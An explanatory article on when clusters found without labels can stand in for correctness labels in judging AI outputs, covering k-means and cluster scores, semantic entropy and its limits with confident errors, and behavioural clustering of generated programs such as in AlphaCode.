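# When clusters found without labels can replace labels in judging AI outputs

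## What a cluster must do to replace a label

Clustering means sorting items into groups by similarity, without defining the groups in advance. It interests people who evaluate AI systems because labels are expensive. A label here is an outside judgement of whether an output is correct, and it must come from a person, an answer key or a reliable checker such as a program that tests code. A language model can write thousands of answers in the time a specialist takes to mark a few dozen. If right answers resembled one another and wrong ones did not, or if the model's internal states differed between the two, clustering the outputs would do part of the marking at almost no cost.

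Clusters can sometimes replace labels. A hundred answers to one arithmetic question may form a large group that agrees on 42 and a scatter of other numbers, and 42 is often right. In other cases, the clusters reflect topic, length, the model's house style, or even an irrelevant word that an experimenter planted in the prompt. These clusters look just as tidy as the ones that reflect correctness.

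### Clusters and their scores

To cluster texts, researchers must first represent each one as a point in a space. They can use an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a separate model computes for a text. Developers train embedding models to give similar lists to texts with similar content. Researchers can also use activations, the numbers inside a neural network while it processes a text, as the point's coordinates. Unlike embeddings, which describe only the text itself, activations may carry information that the text does not show, so some researchers look there for signs of truth and error.

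The most common procedure is k-means, where k is the number of clusters and the user picks it in advance. scikit-learn's *Clustering*, the manual page of a widely used programming library, breaks it into three steps:

1. Choose k starting centres, for instance k of the points at random.
2. Assign every point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of its points, then return to step 2, until the centres hardly move.

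The aim is to make one quantity small, the within-cluster sum of squares or inertia:

Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²

Here xᵢ is a point and μⱼ a centre, so the sum adds up each point's squared distance to its nearest centre. The total spread of the data is fixed, so minimising the inertia means finding the k centres that account for as much of the variance as possible. The procedure can settle on a poor solution if the starting centres are unlucky, so users run it several times. It assumes roundish clusters and, according to scikit-learn, works poorly on elongated ones. It also always returns k groups, so if asked for two clusters it will cut even a single featureless cloud in half.

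The silhouette score is one of several scores for judging a clustering. It is an internal validity index, which means it uses only the points and their grouping, without labels. For each point, let a be the average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b), which ranges from −1 to 1, and the score for the whole clustering is the average over all points.

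Purity and the Rand index compare the clusters with known classes, so they need labels. Purity is the share of items that belong to the most common class in their cluster. *Evaluation of clustering*, a section of an information retrieval textbook from the Stanford NLP Group, gives an example with 17 items in three clusters. The most common classes have 5, 4 and 3 members, so purity is 12/17, or about 0.71. Purity is easy to inflate because it rises as clusters get smaller, reaching 1 when every item has its own cluster. It is also high when most items belong to one class. If 90% of a model's answers are correct, any grouping of its answers has a purity of at least 0.9.

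The Rand index measures how often clusters and classes agree on pairs of items. The textbook's 17 items make 136 pairs. In 20 of them the two items share both a cluster and a class, and in 72 they share neither, so clusters and classes agree on 92 of the 136 pairs, or 0.68. Random groupings would also agree on many pairs, and the adjusted Rand index corrects for this. Here 40 pairs share a cluster and 44 share a class, so chance alone would produce about 40 × 44 / 136 ≈ 12.9 pairs that share both. By convention, the index uses the average of 40 and 44, which is 42, as the maximum. The adjusted index is then (20 − 12.9) / (42 − 12.9), or about 0.24, which is weak agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match.

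A high silhouette means that the groups are compact and far apart, but the Stanford NLP Group cautions that good internal scores need not make a clustering useful. Scores that use labels compare one partition with another, regardless of the class names. Purity also uses the labels to assign each cluster its most common class. Even in a favourable case, with only two clusters and equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a purity of 0.9 shows only that the clusters would separate right from wrong fairly well if somebody knew which was which.

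### Alignment, naming and transfer

People hoped to use clusters to reduce labelling long before language models existed. Semi-supervised learning, a branch of machine learning that combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones, often relies on the cluster assumption, which holds that points in the same cluster are likely to share a class. This means the boundary between classes lies in sparse regions. When the assumption is true, people need far fewer labels. For example, if ten thousand emails form two tight groups, one of spam and one of ordinary mail, a handful of labels can be enough to classify them all.

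The assumption puts no number on "likely" and does not fix how to measure similarity. The same emails will form different clusters by language, sender or length, depending on the measure. One class may also spread over several clusters, and the assumption does not determine which class a given cluster belongs to. Semi-supervised learning can match clusters to classes using its few labelled examples, but a method meant to work without labels needs another way to do it.

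A clustering must meet three conditions before it can replace labels, and it can fail each one separately. The boundary between clusters must match the boundary between right and wrong outputs (alignment). A person or a rule must decide which cluster is the correct one (naming). The match must also hold on data beyond those on which anyone checked it, whether new questions or a new version of the model (transfer). If the clusters align perfectly but are named the wrong way round, accuracy is zero. *MLRD 15*, a set of slides from a University of Cambridge machine-learning course, advises anyone who wants labels in the output to put labels in the input, since matching clusters to classes takes some labelled data anyway.

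No algorithm, however clever, can always tell which answers are correct from the outputs alone. Suppose someone samples a hundred answers from a company's assistant to the question "In which month does the contract dated 03/04/2026 begin?" Seventy give March and thirty give April. March is correct if the contract came from the New York office, but April is correct if it came from London, where people write the day first. The question, the answers, their embeddings, the model's activations, and every distance, cluster and silhouette score are the same in both cases, even though the correct answer differs.

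Any procedure that uses only these things must give the same verdicts in both worlds. If it marks a share *a* of the answers correctly in one world, it marks 1 − *a* correctly in the other, so its average accuracy over the two is always 50%. Taking more samples doesn't help because, in statistical terms, the data do not identify the answer key.

The argument also applies to whether the clusters track correctness at all. Suppose a third answer key counts an answer as correct only if it gives the day as well as the month, and half of the March answers and half of the April answers do. The outputs still fall into the same two groups by month, but those groups are now unrelated to correctness. Transfer to new contracts is no safer, because next week's may come from the other office.

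Clustering can still be useful for judging outputs, but only with an assumption about how the outputs were produced. One such assumption is that, on questions like these, the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. Another is that false statements have similar representations inside the network. Either may well be true of a particular model and set of questions, but checking requires cases where the answers are already known.

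### Why topic gets in first

How believable such an assumption is depends on which outputs are clustered together. In within-question clustering, all the outputs answer the same question, so topic and difficulty are fixed. In across-question clustering, the outputs answer different questions, so topic, difficulty and format vary along with correctness. Properties like these, which are distinct from correctness, are domain features. Mixing questions introduces domain features that tend to be large, but some can remain even within one question, since two solutions to the same problem can differ in style or method.

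In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared text embeddings of responses from 43 language models to 50 open-ended prompts. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Responses to different prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11. Responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief, had a median of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the team told the ideas apart. Sharing a prompt therefore raised the similarity by about 0.6, leaving about 0.3 for all other differences between responses. These were creative prompts with no right answers, but if answers to a mixture of questions are embedded in this way, their clusters will probably follow the questions too.

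Suppose, for example, that outputs differ only in topic and correctness, each measured on its own axis. Half are about algebra and half about geometry, and half of the outputs on each topic are correct. The average algebra output lies 4 units from the average geometry output on the topic axis, while the average correct output lies 1 unit from the average incorrect one on the correctness axis. Individual outputs scatter around these averages with a variance of 1 on each axis. The variance is then 2² + 1 = 5 on the topic axis and 0.5² + 1 = 1.25 on the correctness axis, for a total variance of 6.25.

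With two clusters, k-means looks for the pair of centres that accounts for the most variance. Splitting the outputs halfway along the topic axis puts the centres about 2.02 units either side of the middle and removes 2.02² ≈ 4.1 of the 6.25 units of variance. Splitting them halfway along the correctness axis puts the centres only 0.90 units either side and removes about 0.8, so k-means splits the outputs by topic. The clusters recover the topic of about 98% of the outputs but get correctness right for only 50%, which is no better than chance. Topic is the salient feature here, meaning that it accounts for much of the variation, and unsupervised methods tend to find the salient feature first.

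A stronger correctness signal does not necessarily help. If the correct and incorrect averages were 3 units apart, a cut on the correctness axis would sort 93% of the outputs correctly. But k-means with two clusters would still split the outputs by topic, because the topic averages are 4 units apart. The result depends on how correctness ranks among all the features in the data, and real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions in which another feature can rank first.

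The obvious remedy is to subtract each topic's average from its outputs. This requires knowing the topics, but that is usually easier than knowing the answers. In the original example, with averages 1 unit apart, the topic axis then contains only noise. A cut along it removes 0.64 units, while a cut along the correctness axis still removes 0.80, so correctness now gives the better split. But that split classifies only about 69% of outputs correctly, because each group's average is half a unit from the boundary and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. It would also be hard to recognize from the compactness of its clusters alone, since cutting pure noise in half already removes 0.64 units.

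Weak alignment also makes the clusters harder to name. When the clusters are perfect, marking a single output is enough to tell which cluster holds the correct outputs. When they are only 69% right, naming them from one marked output gives the right answer only 69% of the time. Marking nine outputs and taking the majority raises that to about 89%.

So far topic and correctness have been independent, and the topic clusters were visibly useless for judging correctness. When the two are related, the clusters can mislead more easily. Suppose a model gets 80% of algebra questions and 40% of geometry questions right, with equal numbers of each, and the clusters recover topic perfectly. If we call every algebra answer "correct" and every geometry answer "incorrect", we are right about 80% of the algebra answers and 60% of the geometry answers, or 70% overall. Calling every answer "correct" would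 score 60%. The ten-point gain makes the clusters seem to track correctness, although they only separate the questions by topic.

The clusters give one verdict to every algebra output and another to every geometry output, so they cannot separate a good proof from a bad one within either topic. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random correct item above a random incorrect one. Here it is about 0.71 across all outputs but exactly 0.5, or chance, within each topic.

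The usual summary scores do not show the difference. The split along the correctness axis in the earlier example, which did track right and wrong answers, had a purity of 0.69 and an adjusted Rand index of about 0.15. The topic clusters here score slightly higher, at 0.70 and 0.16. Their accuracy can also fall sharply when the model changes. If the next version gets 80% of geometry and 40% of algebra right, the same clusters with the same names are right 30% of the time. Topic clusters can still help someone find where a model is weak, but they cannot be used to decide which of its answers to throw out. Readers of a study that reports only the pooled 70% cannot tell that its clusters track topic rather than correctness.

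### How many clusters there are

In both examples, the number of clusters was assumed to be two, which matches the two classes, correct and incorrect. But answers can be wrong in many ways, so incorrect outputs may form several groups. People can misjudge how many groups a set of outputs contains, even when all the outputs answer one prompt.

In 2025 Jiang and colleagues made the disputed claim that language models are converging on an "Artificial Hivemind" of similar outputs. In their leading example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the responses "form just two primary clusters", one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. The accompanying figure showed the embeddings of the responses projected onto the two directions in which they vary most.

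Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 mostly newer models and twelve subjects, including time, and collected 750 responses for each subject. The two directions in the picture held only 25% to 41% of the variance. The team then clustered the responses in at least 128 dimensions, using three methods that set the number of clusters automatically. The first fits a mixture of rounded clumps and penalises each extra clump. The second, HDBSCAN, identifies dense regions separated by sparse ones. The third links each response to its nearest neighbours and splits the network at any natural breaks. The team also ran all three methods on 2,150 time metaphors from 43 models, which the original researchers had shared, and on random subsets of those metaphors matched in size to the new collection.

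| Method | New responses (750 per subject, 12 subjects) | Original researchers' responses (2,150) | Subsets of the original responses (750) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model, 128 dimensions | 22–41 | 42 | 16–18 |
| HDBSCAN | 6–17 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Neighbour network | 4–23 | 4 | 1–3 |

At these settings, no method chose two clusters for any of the new sets or for the full original one. This is decent evidence against two clusters but poor evidence for any other number, since the answers range from 4 to 42 on the same 2,150 texts. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture model can split too finely in many dimensions, and they put more weight on finding more than two clusters than on the exact number. The smaller subsets of the original data fit their conclusion less well, because two of the three methods find three clusters or fewer there. The team attributes this to the coarser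 geometry of those embeddings, in which neighbouring groups merge. Deliberately coarse settings also produce exactly two clusters on the full original set, for instance when HDBSCAN requires at least 50 responses per cluster. Across 11,760 runs of HDBSCAN on the new responses with different settings, 11% gave two clusters or fewer, and most of those runs required large clusters.

The number of clusters depends on the points, the clustering method, its settings and the sample size. An analyst who reports a number without varying the last three is reporting a result of their own choices.

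The strongest evidence does not depend on geometry. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, read each response and note what the response compared time to. A response could contain more than one comparison. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the new responses. Weavers appeared in 13.6%, less often than sculptors or pickpockets. In the original researchers' own responses, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. One idea dominated, with a long tail of rare ones, and the supposed second cluster was a small part of that tail. One weakness is that language models did nearly all the readings, including the blind second reading of 200 responses that served as a check. But anyone with the responses can easily check whether one compares time to a river.

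When clusters are used to judge answers, their shape matters as much as their number. Suppose 80% of a model's answers to a question are correct and resemble one another, while the wrong answers are scattered. k-means works best with clusters of similar size, so if it is set to find two, it may split the large group and put correct answers in both clusters.

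## Sampled answers grouped by meaning

Semantic entropy avoids that problem because it doesn't use distances or a fixed number of clusters. It groups two answers together only if they mean the same thing, so a question may end up with one group or ten. It then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced this method as a way to predict, without labels, when a language model's answer is wrong.

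### From ten answers to one number

The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to one question. A language model chooses each word partly at random, so its answers can differ from one run to the next. A setting called temperature controls how much.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well. A smaller language model checks both directions. It also sees the question, since "Paris" asserts nothing on its own.
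3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy of the totals:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of group c. If the model's probabilities are not available, the share of sampled answers in each group can replace them. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times, and it names Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. The entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10 or about 2.30. Ten identical answers give 0, even if all ten wrongly name Sydney.

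Grouping by meaning keeps differences in wording from counting as uncertainty. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if all three count as different answers, but 0.33 if the two Paris answers are merged.

Semantic entropy gives the whole question a single score without deciding which group of answers is correct, so Canberra and Sydney both get 0.90 in the example above. The method assumes that models are right more often on questions with low scores. It groups answers within one question but uses the score to compare different questions, so the score probably depends a good deal on how hard each question is.

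### The original tests

Kuhn and colleagues tested the score on OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers each to trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and questions about a supplied passage from the CoQA dataset. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Simply counting the groups did nearly as well on TriviaQA, at 0.79, but worse on CoQA, at 0.66. On TriviaQA, OPT's sampled answers had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings for questions it got wrong and 1.89 for questions it got right.

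In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues narrowed the method's target to confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For instance, when a model is asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes gives the correct variant of a protein and sometimes a different one.

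The team tested six open models on five datasets, for 30 combinations, and again sampled ten answers per question. GPT-3.5 judged which answers entailed each other. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning. P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when rating its own answer, scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the models' activations with correctness labels scored 0.687, and it did worse when the training questions came from a different dataset.

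So a method that uses no labels beat a classifier trained on them, although the classifier was simple and had 400 training questions per dataset. The test conditions also suited semantic entropy. Some datasets include passages that contain the answers, and the team withheld those passages because models that could read them made too few mistakes to study.

Farquhar and colleagues show a case where the grouping goes wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in two groups and flagged a confabulation. Whether two answers mean the same thing depends on how much detail the question calls for.

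Longer texts need an extra step because two biographies of one person can include different facts without contradicting each other. The team split each text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this method had a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true.

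### Comparisons since 2025

Semantic entropy does less well in newer tests. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, found that longer answers tend to split into more groups. When Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from the SQuAD dataset, the correlation between average answer length and number of groups was 0.83. In the extreme case, every answer to a question forms its own group. If the score is calculated from each group's share of the answers rather than from probabilities, all such questions get the same score (2.30 for ten answers) and cannot be ranked.

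Their alternative does away with groups and uses graded similarities between all pairs of answers:

SNNE = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ)/τ)

Here f is the similarity of two answers, n is the number of answers, and τ sets how much the closest matches dominate. Two answers that nearly agree now count as less uncertain than two that have nothing in common. On the SQuAD questions, this measure's AUROC was 0.07 higher than semantic entropy's.

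Other work questions whether sampling is worth the extra computation. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) uses a single answer and groups the words the model might have chosen at each step, so that "TV" and "television" pool their probabilities. The method performed about as well as the best sampling methods. But clustering added little on TriviaQA's short questions, where the method's AUROC was between 0.876 and 0.902 across six models and the plain probability of the answer gave 0.861 to 0.891.

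### The argument that it is only clustering

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that the mainstream ways to measure a language model's uncertainty are all forms of unsupervised clustering, so they measure whether its answers are consistent rather than correct. Semantic entropy is the clearest example because it explicitly groups answers.

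Graph-based scores do something similar without assigning any answer to a group. They treat the answers as points in a network and link each pair by its similarity. If aᵢⱼ is the similarity that a language model reports when it compares answer i with answer j, the calculation is:

wᵢⱼ = (aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ) / 2

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

U = Σₖ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

W is the table of all the weights wᵢⱼ, D is a diagonal matrix that holds each answer's total weight, and I is the identity matrix. L is the normalised graph Laplacian, and its eigenvalues λₖ are numbers that describe how the answers are connected. Each group of answers with no links to the others contributes exactly one eigenvalue of 0, which adds 1 to U, so U works as a soft count of meanings. For two answers with similarity s to each other and 1 to themselves, U is 2/(1 + s), which is 1 if they are identical, 2 if they are unrelated, and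 about 1.33 if s is 0.5.

The two scores can rank questions differently even when both are computed from the same groups. The table shows this for ten answers, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between groups.

| How ten answers split | Semantic entropy (nats) | Graph score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 | 3 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | 3 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 1.09 | 3 |

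If ten sampled answers split evenly between two meanings, the question is more uncertain by semantic entropy than if they split 8, 1 and 1 among three, but less uncertain by the graph score. Both scores are lowest when all ten answers are identical.

Chen and colleagues tested how far such scores agree. They had Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, answer science questions from the QASC dataset, then compared the 10% of questions that each score ranked as most uncertain. The lists from semantic entropy and the graph score shared about 24% of their questions, those from semantic entropy and P(True) about 15%, and those from the graph score and P(True) about 37%. Two random lists would share 10%. They measured overlap by Jaccard similarity (the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one), which was 0.134, 0.080 and 0.224 for the three pairs.

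The overlap is very low, but the scores could still be good at finding errors. Suppose the model got 40% of the questions wrong, and two scores each filled their top 10% with a random selection of wrong answers. Both lists would contain only errors, but they would share about a quarter of their questions, for a Jaccard similarity of about 0.14. Someone who sends the most uncertain answers to a human reviewer will still send very different ones depending on the score. The low overlap also casts some doubt on the claim that these scores all measure the same thing.

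The case for calling P(True) a form of clustering is weaker. It rests on a plot in which the activations behind high and low scores fall in separate regions. But the model computes P(True) from its activations, so activations that produce different scores must differ somehow, and the method never groups any answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism is different. Their main conclusion still holds without this step, because none of these scores comes from checking an answer against anything outside the model, such as which office the contract dated 03/04/2026 came from.

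One reply is that an uncertainty score should describe what a model believes, even if the belief is false. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) formalizes this by splitting total uncertainty about meaning into the spread of answers under one given model and the uncertainty about which model is right, given the training data. Semantic entropy measures only the first part. A model that has learned a common myth may show almost no spread, even if other models that fit the same data would disagree with it. Chen and colleagues accept that measuring belief is useful in research, but argue that a score showing high confidence in a falsehood does not protect someone who relies on the answer.

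Semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained a misconception. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly set those cases aside in their paper and never offered the method as a test for every kind of error. Missing these errors limits the method's scope but doesn't make it useless.

Grouping sampled answers by meaning can still catch many errors. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. Of those errors, 150 vary between samples and 50 are confident errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time. A perfect filter for varying errors would remove the 150 and raise accuracy from 80% to 94% on the remaining answers. It would miss the 50 confident errors because their entropy is 0. The limitation therefore matters more when confident errors are more common.

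### How common confident errors are

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted how often models repeat the same wrong answer across samples. They took each model's most likely answer to a question, sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, and called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. They tested nine open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of all errors.

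If this trend continues, semantic entropy will help less with better models. In the example above, suppose a larger model makes only 30 varying errors but still 50 confident ones. The perfect filter would then raise accuracy from 92% to about 95%, a gain of 3 points instead of 14. But Tan and colleagues tested models from 2024 on fairly easy factual questions, and the results may differ for newer models or harder tasks.

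The number of confident errors also depends on how they are defined. If a model gives a wrong answer 95% of the time, there is only a 46% chance that 15 samples will all agree with it, so a slightly looser rule would find more confident errors. Sampling at a higher temperature would find fewer. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) instead estimates a model's confidence in its wrong answer and sets a threshold.

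Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods separate each kind of error from correct answers. The ranges below cover four models and both datasets.

| Method | AUROC on errors that vary | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on activations, trained with labels | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

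Semantic entropy often does worse than chance on self-consistent errors, partly because the team selected errors whose sampled answers had almost no variation in meaning, while some correct answers do vary. The other methods also do worse on these errors, which is more informative because the team didn't use their scores to select the errors. The classifier holds up best, but it needs labels.

These figures also show how a respectable average can hide the problem. If a share *q* of the errors is self-consistent, and the correct answers are the same throughout, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

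AUROC(all errors) = q × AUROC(self-consistent) + (1 − q) × AUROC(varying)

If the AUROC is 0.45 for self-consistent errors and 0.90 for varying ones, an overall AUROC of 0.79 would mean that about a quarter of the errors are self-consistent. Farquhar and colleagues tested different models, so this is not an estimate for theirs, but it shows that a method can reach a score like theirs and still be unable to find a large group of errors. Chen and colleagues want evaluators to test uncertainty scores on confident errors in particular. They also propose fixing the false alarm rate below 0.1% of correct answers and reporting the share of errors a score then catches.

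Whether a model repeats its errors also depends on the kind of question. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave multiple-choice tests to 16 open models, the newest from 2024. They varied the prompt, for example by shuffling the answer options, instead of sampling repeatedly. They called a result persistent if two random versions of the prompt led to the same choice at least 80% of the time. Most errors were persistent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, but far more errors changed with the prompt on Med-HALT, a medical test.

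Models with the same accuracy can differ in how often their answers change with the prompt. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both got about 35% of the Med-HALT questions right, but changing the prompt altered Llama 2's answers to 61% of the questions and Llama 3's to only 31%. No single rate of confident errors can apply to all models and subjects.

Ganesh and colleagues also tried four common error-detection scores on TruthfulQA, Med-HALT and a third test based on Wikipedia. Average scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of score and test, but between right and wrong answers in only six. Those six were all among the eight combinations on Med-HALT and the Wikipedia test, and none was on TruthfulQA, where errors persist. Their conclusion that the scores detect consistency rather than correctness goes too far, because consistency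 seems to carry information about correctness on some sets of questions, though little or none on others.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models can be wrong with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. Resampling the same prompt will not bring out that knowledge. These confident errors do more harm if developers use a model's most common answer as a training label, because training then reinforces the mistake.

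### Asking the model to choose among its answers

Semantic entropy uses only the sizes of the groups, but Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, show the model what the groups contain. They sample answers, group them by meaning, and turn one answer from each group into an option in a multiple-choice question. For the Australian example, the options would be Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and "None of the above". The model then answers this question, and the probability it gives to an option is the confidence score for that answer.

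This adds the naming step that semantic entropy leaves out. Canberra and Sydney now get different scores, and an answer that the model gave only three times in ten can get the higher one. The grouping rule is also looser because it can join answers that merely do not contradict each other, so it would probably put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in the same group.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on seven open models with eight extra samples per question. The AUROC was 0.924 to 0.940 on TriviaQA and 0.821 to 0.853 on Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, and the method beat semantic entropy and the other baselines throughout. To find out where the gain came from, the team removed one component at a time:

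| Version | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.924–0.940 | 0.821–0.853 |
| Every sampled answer as its own option | 0.874–0.914 | 0.741–0.787 |
| No extra samples, which reduces it to P(True) | 0.737–0.890 | 0.609–0.799 |

Clustering helps here because the probability of one answer would otherwise be divided among several options that mean the same thing. But clustering only groups the options, and the judgement comes from the model.

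The confidence scores are also closer to real probabilities. The team measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. On TriviaQA, the method scored 0.072 to 0.118, while semantic entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, scored 0.094 to 0.158. The comparison is a little unfair to semantic entropy, which was never meant as a probability. The new method needs the model's output probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold.

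Cao and colleagues do not report separate results for confident errors. If all the samples name Sydney, there is only one group, and the model chooses between Sydney and "None of the above". This is close to P(True), which asks the model whether Sydney is correct. In tests by Tan and colleagues, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors. The new method may therefore catch some confident errors that semantic entropy cannot, but it is likely to miss many, because the same model that made the mistake chooses among the options.

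## Programs grouped by what they do

When the outputs are programs, a computer can compare two of them by running both on the same inputs, so nobody has to ask a model whether they mean the same thing. Behavioural clustering does this with many programs written for one task and groups those that give identical outputs on every test input. It needs test inputs but not the correct outputs for them.

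### AlphaCode's ten submissions

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, used behavioural clustering in a DeepMind system for programming contests. A contest problem comes with a few example inputs and their right outputs, while the organisers keep a larger set of tests hidden. AlphaCode could submit ten programs per problem, which it chose in four steps:

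1. Sample up to a million programs from a language model, half in Python and half in C++.
2. Discard those that fail the example tests. This removes about 99% but can still leave thousands.
3. Have a second model write new test inputs from the problem description, run the remaining programs on them, and group programs with identical outputs.
4. Submit one program from each group, starting with the largest.

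Clustering keeps the system from spending several submissions on programs that do the same thing. Picking programs from the largest group first and the smallest last worked best. Li and colleagues suggest this is because correct programs behave alike, while programs can be wrong in many ways.

With a million samples per problem, clustering raised the share of validation problems that the largest model solved from 31.8% to 34.2%. A smaller model with about 1 billion parameters improved from 24.2% to 28.4%, but gained nothing with only 1,000 samples. The largest model gained more with 1,000 samples, about 4 points, than with a million.

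AlphaCode still relied on labels before and after clustering. The example tests eliminated most of the candidate programs. The clusters only determined which of the remaining programs to submit, and the hidden tests then determined which of the ten submissions, if any, was correct.

### Answering only when enough programs agree

Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, used clusters to decide whether to answer at all. For each task, they sampled 50 programs from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku, two older language models. GPT-4o also wrote the test inputs. The method doesn't filter programs by example tests. Its confidence score is the share of programs in the largest group. If the score reaches a threshold, the method returns any program from that group. Otherwise, it declines to answer.

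The table shows results on 212 contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The thresholds come from Ravuri's (2025) master's thesis on the same experiments, *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in Code Generation with Functional Clustering*.

| Rule | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return a random program | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| Always return one from the largest group | 51% | 49% | 0% |
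| Answer if the largest group holds at least 34% | 37% | up to 2% | about 61% |
| Answer if the largest group holds at least 57% | 16% | 0% | 84% |

Choosing the largest group turns 16 points of wrong answers into correct ones. The 34% threshold then removes about 47 points of wrong answers, along with 14 points of correct ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong program does more harm than no program, but the method leaves most tasks unanswered.

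The paper describes the 2% as the error rate among returned answers, but the counts suggest it is a share of all tasks. Raising the limit from 0% to 1% increased the number of solved tasks in the full benchmark only from 33 to 36, and a single mistake among 37 answers would already make the error rate 2.7%. If 2% means up to four of the 212 tasks, then as many as 5% of the returned answers were wrong.

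Ravuri and Amarasinghe also left out seven tasks that accept several different outputs, and the method had failed on all seven. With them included, it solved 31% of tasks at the 2% limit and 15% at the 0% limit.

The team chose the thresholds using the labels of the same tasks, which partly explains the zero-error result. Even a method that was wrong 5% of the time would have an 18% chance of getting 33 answers right in a row. The thresholds ranged from 70% to 84% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python functions, and from 34% to 57% on LiveCodeBench, so anyone who uses the method on a new kind of task will probably need some labels to set the threshold.

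The paper offers a statistical guarantee, but it covers only the size of the group. If a group's true share is C, the chance that its share among n samples reaches a higher threshold τ is at most:

exp(−n [τ ln(τ/C) + (1 − τ) ln((1 − τ)/(1 − C))])

If a behaviour's true share is 37%, the chance that it reaches a 57% threshold in 100 samples is at most about 0.0003. So 100 programs are enough to measure how often the models produce a given behaviour. But a wrong behaviour with a true share of 70% would still pass almost every time.

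### Why behaviour is a better measure than text

The case for grouping programs by behaviour is that programs that give the same output on every valid input are either all correct or all incorrect. If all the programs in a group match in this way, one label is enough for the whole group.

Text similarity offers no such guarantee. Suppose the task is to return the position of the largest number in a list, counting from 1, and to return the first position if several numbers tie. This Python function is correct:

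```
def largest(xs):
    best = 0
    for i in range(len(xs)):
        if xs[i] > xs[best]:
            best = i
    return best + 1
```

Changing `>` to `>=` makes the function return the last of the tied positions. For the list [4, 9, 9], the output changes from 2 to 3, which is wrong. The two versions would probably have almost identical embeddings because they differ by one character. Another correct solution might sort the list first and share almost no lines with the original, so its embedding could be much further from the original's.

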